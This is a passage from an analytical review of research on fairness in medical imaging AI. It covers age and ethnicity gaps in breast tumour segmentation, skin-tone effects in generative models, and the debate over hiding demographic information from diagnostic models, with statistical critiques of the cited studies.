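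The ratios in the two papers also don't show that the balanced network was much fairer than the original one, because they count different things. The follow-up repeats the audit's ratio of 0.699 for the machine outlines and gives 0.871 for the balanced network. The 0.871 counts outlines with a Dice score above 0.8, which about 54% of young and 62% of older women had. The 0.699 must still refer to the top quarter of cases. It implies that 29% of older women had a high-quality outline. If that meant a Dice score above 0.8, the other 71% would have scored 0.8 or less, and the older women's average could not have reached 0.861.

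### Density, size and complete misses

Parikh and colleagues conclude that young women's cases are intrinsically harder to learn. In terms of the group's earlier analysis, this could mean that irreducible error is higher for young women because their images contain less information about where the tumour ends. But they reach this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, and they do so incompletely. Neither breast study tried the more direct test from the group's 2023 paper, which is to add patients from the worse-served group in steps.

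The usual explanation is breast density, which tends to be higher in younger women. Neither study measured density. Much of the evidence for its effect comes from mammograms, where dense tissue and tumours both look white. But MAMA-MIA uses MRI scans, in which a contrast agent in the blood makes tumours appear bright. Normal breast tissue also takes up some contrast, usually less after menopause, which would fit the better results in women over 55. MAMA-MIA records menopausal status for about 1,100 of the women, so researchers could at least check whether it predicts the scores better than age does.

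Tumour size is another possible cause, because the same outlining error lowers the Dice score more for small structures. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* gives the example of children, whose smaller organs can score lower even if a model outlines them equally well. If a model outlines a spherical tumour 1 mm inside its true edge all the way round, the Dice score is 0.68 for a tumour 10 mm across and 0.84 for one 20 mm across.

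In MAMA-MIA, however, tumour size should raise young women's scores. Their tumours were on average 66% larger in volume than older women's, and two simple measures of shape did not differ significantly between the groups. A 20 mm tumour with 66% more volume would be about 24 mm across, and the same 1 mm error would then give a score of 0.87 instead of 0.84. Size alone should therefore not produce this gap, and may hide part of it. But young women could still have a group of very small tumours that the average hides, and the studies do not report scores by tumour size.

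The gap may also come more from tumours the network misses completely than from slightly less accurate edges. Scores vary more among young women (standard deviation 0.23, against 0.19 for older women), which would be consistent with the network sometimes missing the tumour. Five extra complete misses per hundred women would be enough to create a gap of 0.04. It would be useful to report misses and edge errors separately, because a missed tumour matters far more to a patient than an edge that is a millimetre out, and it needs a different remedy.

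Parikh and colleagues also cite a plot of the network's representations to support their explanation. But the three age groups are almost completely mixed in the plot, which gives little reason to think that young women's cases form a distinct kind.

### A test on European patients

The best outside evidence comes from a competition reported in *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). Twenty teams trained tumour-outlining systems on the American scans, and the systems were then tested on 516 patients from Spain, Poland and Lithuania. Local clinicians made the reference outlines starting from their own rough sketches, so the outlines were not affected by the errors of MAMA-MIA's original network.

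The best team's average Dice score was 0.736. Garrucho and colleagues found no systematic difference by age, menopausal status or breast density. Dice scores were lower for small tumours and for tumours of the luminal subtype, which often have irregular edges. The DTU studies did not adjust for subtype, although MAMA-MIA records it for almost every patient.

This is evidence against a large age gap and against breast density as a strong cause, but it doesn't rule out a gap of 0.04. Only 50 of the 574 European patients (the 516 and another 58 used for validation) were under 40, and 261 were 60 or older. If scores vary as much as in the DTU studies, the estimated gap between these two groups has a standard error of about 0.03. The challenge's significance tests compare strong teams with weak ones, not age groups. Even the winning team had an average disparity of 0.047 between its best and worst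 patient groups, on a scale that combines the Dice score with a measure of edge distance.

In *Divergence-aware training with automatic subgroup mitigation for breast tumor segmentation*, Poeta, Vargas and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce such disparities by finding subgroups on which their network did badly and giving those patients more weight during training. They report that both accuracy and fairness improved. They came fifth in the challenge, with a fairness score of 0.9532 out of 1. The winners had almost the same fairness score (0.9531) without any such weighting, and a clearly higher Dice score, so better training in general may help the worst-served patients as much as a special fairness method does.

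Age gaps are not universal in breast imaging either. *MamaDino* (2026) describes a model that predicts from mammograms who will develop breast cancer within three years. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.75 across age groups in patients similar to its training data, and about 0.66 to 0.69 in a separate group from Oxford. Predicting future cancer is a different task from outlining an existing tumour, so these results provide little evidence about the cause of the gap in MAMA-MIA.

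### Ethnicity and the problem of small groups

The October audit also compared ethnic groups. Of the women in MAMA-MIA, 74.9% were Caucasian, 16.0% African American, 5.7% Asian and 3.4% from other minorities. The Asian and other-minority groups contain only about 86 and 51 women, respectively.

The pooled data showed no significant ethnic difference in Dice score (p = 0.166), and the share of cases scoring in the top quarter differed by only 3 percentage points, compared with 10 within I-SPY 2. Parikh and colleagues conclude that pooling the cohorts had hidden an ethnic bias. Pooling can do this when a network does worse on Asian women in one cohort and better on them in another, because the two differences cancel out in the average.

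But small groups also produce large differences by chance. If I-SPY 2 has the same ethnic mix as the whole collection, it includes about 56 Asian women and 33 from other minorities. The share in the top quarter would then have a standard error of about 6 percentage points for the Asian women and 8 for the others. A 10-point difference between the best and worst of four groups would not be surprising even if the network were equally accurate for all of them, and the audit gives no significance test for it. It makes sense to check each cohort separately, but this difference is weak evidence of bias.

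The two measures also gave different results. HD95 was significantly worse for Asian women (p = 0.0046), and the worst-served group reached the top quarter 0.52 times as often as the best-served group. The measures can differ because a stray patch far from the tumour hardly changes the overlap but can greatly increase the distance between the edges.

Adjusting for cohort shrank the ethnic effect by 64% on HD95 but by only 6% on the Dice score. Parikh and colleagues infer that the HD95 difference came largely from the cohorts and that the Dice difference is intrinsic. The first inference is reasonable, but the second is not, because there was no significant Dice difference to explain. The European challenge did not compare ethnic groups, so it cannot show whether ethnicity affects accuracy.

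### Skin tone in generated images

The group has clearer evidence of a gap in dermatology, though for a different kind of model. López-Pérez, Hauberg and Feragen (2025), in *Are generative models fair?*, studied a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. It can also generate new images, which developers might use to fill gaps in training data.

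They used Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions that annotators had sorted into six skin types from lightest to darkest. It has 7,755 images of types 1 and 2 but only 2,168 of types 5 and 6. In each of ten repetitions, they set aside 500 light-skin and 500 dark-skin images for testing, then trained networks on sets of 1,668 images showing only light skin, only dark skin, or an equal mix of both.

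Networks reconstructed a skin tone more accurately when they were trained on more images of it, as under-representation predicts. But López-Pérez and colleagues found that the network trained on balanced data still reconstructed light skin better. Networks trained only on dark skin were also slightly less accurate on dark skin than networks trained only on light skin were on light skin. The paper shows the errors as box plots without giving the averages, so the exact size of the gap is unclear. The network's built-in measure of uncertainty was about the same for both groups, so it did not reflect the difference in accuracy.

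Skin tone may not be the cause, because *Are generative models fair?* points out that the specific diseases also differed considerably between the groups. The light-skin examples tended to show clearly defined spots, while the dark-skin ones tended to show diffuse rashes, which may be harder to reconstruct. The researchers leave open how much each factor contributes.

This matters for attempts to correct under-representation with artificial images. In *DermDiff*, Munia and Imran (2025) generated skin images from text descriptions to add under-represented groups to a training set, and report that this could reduce racial bias in diagnosis. But the generator in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) did not produce steadily darker skin when prompted for darker skin types. Lighting and camera settings could explain some of that, but developers need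 to check that such images represent patients with dark skin before using them to help those patients.

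## Should a model be prevented from recognising a patient's sex, age or race?

The studies so far measured how accurate models are for different groups of patients. A separate worry is that a network may recognise a patient's group and treat the patient differently because of it. Many researchers have therefore tried to build networks whose representations contain no information about sex, age or race. Feragen's group argues that this is usually the wrong goal, because such a model may have to make more mistakes or give misleading risk estimates. Some evidence, mostly from tests at new hospitals, supports removing this information.

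### What networks can recognise

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans. The networks were highly accurate, and differences in disease or anatomy did not explain why. Olsen reports in the news article *Study: AI deep learning models can predict race from imaging results* that one network still worked on images so heavily filtered that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. In an article from Emory University (2022), Gichoya warns that if a model relied on race and made race-specific errors, radiologists would have no way of noticing.

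Gichoya's team trained its networks to recognise race. Glocker and colleagues studied networks trained only to detect disease, and found that their representations also differed between groups. These networks therefore encode the patient's group, in that someone could infer it from the representation better than by chance. However, they encoded it much less strongly than networks trained to recognise it, and Glocker and colleagues stress that a model does not necessarily use the information it encodes.

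### Hiding the group completely

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that hiding a patient's group from the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. They start with the strictest requirement, that representations have the same distribution in every group. The model computes its predictions from the representation alone, so the predictions must also have the same distribution in every group. If the model flags 20% of men as sick, it must also flag 20% of women.

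This forces errors when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose 10% of group A and 30% of group B are sick, and the model flags a share q of each group. Wherever the share flagged differs from the share who are sick, the model must have missed sick patients or flagged healthy ones. So:

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |q − 0.1| + |q − 0.3| ≥ 0.2

If 10% of group A and 30% of group B are sick, and a model flags the same share of each group, its error rates for the two groups sum to at least 20 percentage points, whatever that share is. If it flags 20% of each group, it makes at least 10 errors per 100 patients in each. If it flags 10%, it can be perfect for A, but it must miss at least 20 of the 30 sick patients in every 100 from B.

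The bound is only a minimum, and many real models already exceed it. A model with a 15% error rate in each group has error rates that sum to 30 points, so the bound alone does not prove that hiding the group would make this model worse. It does show that a model cannot be very accurate if the group is hidden. In an extreme case such as breast cancer, nobody would want a model to flag men and women equally often. The problem also grows with the number of diseases a model predicts, because a long list of correct diagnoses can reveal the patient's group.

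### Hiding the group among patients with the same diagnosis

A weaker requirement is that a patient's group can't be predicted from the representation among sick patients or among healthy ones. The model can then flag more people in the group with more disease, while its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same in both groups. But its risk scores can't be right for both groups.

Suppose that in the same two groups, 40% of sick patients and 10% of healthy patients receive a particular score. Among 100 patients from A, 4 of the 10 sick and 9 of the 90 healthy receive it, so their actual risk is 4/13, or 31%. Among 100 patients from B, 12 of the 30 sick and 7 of the 70 healthy receive it, so their risk is 12/19, or 63%. Any single risk the model assigns to this score is wrong for at least one group. The model therefore can't have calibration by groups, which would require, for example,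 that 20% of the patients given a risk of 20% in each group are ill. The exception is a model that separates sick and healthy patients perfectly.

Petersen and colleagues also object that one diagnosis covers both mild and severe disease. If the women with a disease tend to have milder cases than the men, the network can make the two groups' representations match only by giving some mildly ill women the same numbers as more severely ill men. It then has to treat similar images differently depending on the patient's sex, so hiding sex in the representation can require the network to use it at an earlier stage.

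The 2023 paper contains no experiments on trained models. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, added them, using five standard datasets of tabular data and two diagnoses from CheXpert X-rays. These are some of the tabular results:

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Group hidden | Group hidden among people with the same outcome |
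|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes) | AUROC | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| | Gap in error rates | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch (occupations) | AUROC | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| | Gap in error rates | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities & Crime (US crime rates) | AUROC | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| | Gap in error rates | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Hiding the group completely lowered the AUROC and widened the gap in error rates on all three datasets. Hiding it only among people with the same outcome reduced accuracy much less and narrowed the gap on two of them. On Communities & Crime the gap grew, although perfect hiding should have eliminated it, so the removal was probably incomplete or the test was too small to measure the gap well.

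None of these three datasets is medical. In some runs, Parikh and colleagues also removed half or three quarters of the positive cases from the group that already had fewer, which makes the harm easier to show than a small difference in disease rates would. They conclude that the chest X-ray experiments support the argument too. They found that most well-known methods for removing demographic information leave much of it in place.

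### Changing only the patient's sex

Another idea is to require that a prediction stay the same if only the patient's sex changes. This seems closer to what people mean by equal treatment, because it allows more positive predictions in a group with more disease.

It is hard to define what changing "only" a patient's sex means. Sex affects torso shape, breast tissue, organ size and the way some diseases appear, and it correlates with body mass index. Developers have to decide which of these should change when they turn a woman's X-ray into a man's. If all of them change, the requirement again becomes equal score distributions among patients with the same diagnosis, which brings back the calibration problem. If only some change, the developers need a correct account of how sex causes each difference in the image. Petersen and colleagues knew of no medical imaging study that had provided one.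 The choice is even harder for race, which is largely a social category.

They suggest that encoding demographics can even be useful. A network might learn the bodily differences that matter for a diagnosis, on a continuous scale, and so work better for mixed-race or nonbinary patients than a system that sorts everyone into fixed groups. They call this a highly idealised view. Their main evidence is Glocker and colleagues' finding that disease models encode demographics relatively weakly. That finding doesn't show that the demographic information the models do encode is medically useful.

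### A test for risk scores

In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) propose that a risk score should be about equally informative for every group. The score should have similar calibration across groups and a similar ability to separate sick from healthy patients, which they measure by the AUROC or a related statistic. Developers could use these criteria instead of testing whether a model can recognise a patient's group.

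A model should be both well calibrated and able to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. If it gives every patient the group's average risk, it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell patients apart. A model that gives 51% to every sick patient and 49% to every healthy one separates them perfectly, but its risks are badly wrong. Standard measures of calibration error tend to make calibration look worse in small groups, so the paper introduces a measure that depends less on group size.

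The paper illustrates the test with two groups in which 2/3 and 1/3 of people have the outcome. The following invented numbers use the same base rates, with 150 patients in each group:

| | Risk score | Patients | Sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (2/3 sick) | 8/9 | 90 | 80 |
| | 1/3 | 60 | 20 |
| Group 2 (1/3 sick) | 2/3 | 60 | 40 |
| | 1/9 | 90 | 10 |

The model is calibrated in both groups because every score equals the true share of sick patients among those who receive it. Its AUROC is 0.80 in both groups. It passes the test even though sick patients in group 1 receive higher scores than sick patients in group 2. Making those scores match would leave the model miscalibrated.

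With a cut-off of 50%, the model flags 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones in both groups. So a model can be calibrated by group and also have equal error rates, at least at some cut-offs. With a cut-off of 70%, the model still flags the same people in group 1 but nobody in group 2. Petersen and colleagues warn that a fair risk score can still lead to an unfair distribution of scarce treatment. They judge the score separately from the decision because the cut-off may be unknown or may change, and because choosing one depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm.

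### Does a model use what it encodes?

A model can encode a patient's group without relying on it, so researchers have looked for ways to measure reliance directly. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025), by researchers in Copenhagen and at DTU, compares the final layers of two classifiers. A final layer multiplies each number in the network's representation of an image by a weight and adds up the results. One layer predicts the diagnosis, and the other is trained on the same fixed representation to predict something else, such as the scanner that took the image. If the two layers have similar weights, the two predictions depend on similar features.

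In a network that recognises parts of a fetus on ultrasound, the scanner could be predicted well from the representation (AUROC 0.91), but the two sets of weights were almost unrelated. The researchers then chose training images so that most pictures of each body part came from one scanner. The weights became more similar, as expected if the network was using the scanner as a shortcut. In a model for predicting premature birth, the weights were moderately related to the length of the cervix, a recognised risk factor, and only weakly to the scanner.

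The method has so far been more informative about scanners than about demographics. The fetal network barely encoded the mother's ethnicity (AUROC 0.59), so it had little information about ethnicity to use. Low similarity also does not rule out a shortcut, although the researchers write that it does. The comparison counts every retained direction in the representation equally, although patients vary much more along some directions than others. Two sets of weights can therefore look unrelated and still produce correlated predictions.

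A more direct test is to change the image. In *Fast diffusion-based counterfactuals for shortcut removal and generation* (2024), Weng, Pegios and colleagues, including Feragen, use an image generator to add or remove a suspected shortcut. The change in the prediction measures how much the model relies on that shortcut. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* points out that this method suits a small object such as a medical device, but is hard to apply to a scanner type or a patient characteristic that affects the whole image. To create an X-ray of the "same patient with a different sex", someone must also decide what else should change.

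For demographic attributes, Petersen and colleagues recommend the method in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). Developers train a series of models that encode an attribute such as age to different degrees, then check whether the models that encode it more strongly are also less fair.

### Evidence from new hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR and found the same relationship. The more accurately a classifier could infer age from a model's representation, the more the model's rate of calling sick patients healthy differed between old and young patients (correlation 0.82).

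They then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals and found that a small gap in Boston did not reliably predict a small gap elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at other hospitals. On average, choosing the model that encoded the least information about the group gave smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The best of six training methods was adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the group from the main network's representation, and the main network is trained to make those predictions fail.

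This is the strongest evidence against treating encoding as harmless, but it is weaker than the published p-values make it look. Some of these values are below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, although the comparison covers only 42 combinations of dataset, disease and attribute. The tests apparently treat 1,000 random resamples of those combinations as independent data, so drawing more resamples would make the p-values smaller.

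The result also fits the group's theory better than it first seems to. Yang and colleagues define fairness as equal error rates at a cut-off. For the "no finding" label, models with smaller gaps in those rates had larger gaps in calibration (correlation −0.85 for age), which is the conflict that Petersen and colleagues describe. The models in the study also still encoded some demographic information, though less of it. The 2023 paper accepts that discouraging unnecessarily strong encoding may help, and Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier methods helped because they removed only some of the information. That is plausible, but testing it would require removing the information in steps and evaluating each model at new hospitals.

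Askari and Golnari's *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) provides later evidence in favour of removal. They took representations of CheXpert images from existing networks, erased the information about sex, race and age that a linear classifier could find, and trained new classifiers on the rest. This reduced the differences in underdiagnosis between age groups. But they measured underdiagnosis at a shared cut-off, so Bernhardt and colleagues' objection applies too. Erasing age may only have stopped the classifiers from giving young patients higher "no finding" scores, without making them better at reading young patients' images.

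### An adversarial model from Feragen's own group

Feragen has also used adversarial training to discourage a model from encoding sex. *Fair Lung Disease Diagnosis from Chest CT* (Parikh and Feragen, 2026) describes the model, which sorts CT scans into healthy, COVID-19 and two types of lung cancer. It was an entry for a competition that scored models on their average performance for men and women.

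The data clearly show the problem the group had described in 2023. Squamous cell carcinoma accounts for 91 of the 481 scans of men (19%) but only 18 of the 408 scans of women (4%). If the representation hid sex completely, the model would have to diagnose this cancer equally often in men and women, and its error rates for that diagnosis in the two groups would add up to at least 14 percentage points.

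The training only discourages encoding, so the paper doesn't strictly contradict the argument, but its conclusions conflict with it. Parikh and Feragen write that similar scores for men and women (0.679 and 0.691) demonstrate that the model no longer relies on gender biases. That doesn't follow, because a model can use a patient's sex and still perform equally well for both sexes. The scores are also averages over five versions of the model, and the gap varied widely between versions, from 0.11 in favour of men to 0.14 in favour of women.

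The paper gives no scores for the same model without adversarial training, so it is unclear whether that training helped. The model was also trained more often on the rare scans of women with cancer, which could explain the result. Six months later, Parikh and Feragen co-authored *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, which argues that hiding demographics is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness.

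### Differences at a shared cut-off

Lotfinia and colleagues found much the same pattern for race as for sex, which suggests that many racial gaps arise after the model has scored the images. None of their 117 chest X-ray models had a significant racial difference in AUROC within either of the two hospitals that record race. But at the shared cut-off, the false-alarm rate differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was typically 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

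As with sex, fewer false alarms usually came with more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model raised false alarms on 13% of X-rays of Hispanic patients and 28% of X-rays of white patients. But it detected 50% of disease in the Hispanic patients and 70% in the white patients.

The typical racial gap in false alarms within a hospital was about 9 or 10 percentage points whether the networks had trained on ordinary data, on racially balanced data or not at all. (The untrained network turned images into numbers using random weights, and only the final classifier learned from X-rays.) Changing what a network learns about race may therefore do little to close this gap.

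For age, however, the AUROC differed significantly between groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, so moving a cut-off cannot fully solve that problem. The evidence that race doesn't affect the AUROC is limited. In Boston, the typical test could detect only differences above about 0.08, and the typical observed difference was 0.06.

The results from Lotfinia and colleagues support the 2023 decision by Feragen's group to leave detection and false-alarm rates aside when comparing overall accuracy, because they show why a model's ranking of patients and its error rates at a cut-off need separate checks. But they also challenge that decision, because an auditor who looked only at the AUROC would have missed nearly all the racial differences they found, and the decision at the cut-off is what affects the patient.

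Checking calibration, the other half of the group's test for risk scores, could help explain these differences. If a model gives Hispanic patients scores that are too low for their risk, developers can correct the scores. If the scores are right and the groups differ in risk, a shared cut-off can still produce unequal error rates, as in the example with base rates of 2/3 and 1/3. The hospital must then decide whether to use a different cut-off for each group. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test corrected scores or separate cut-offs.
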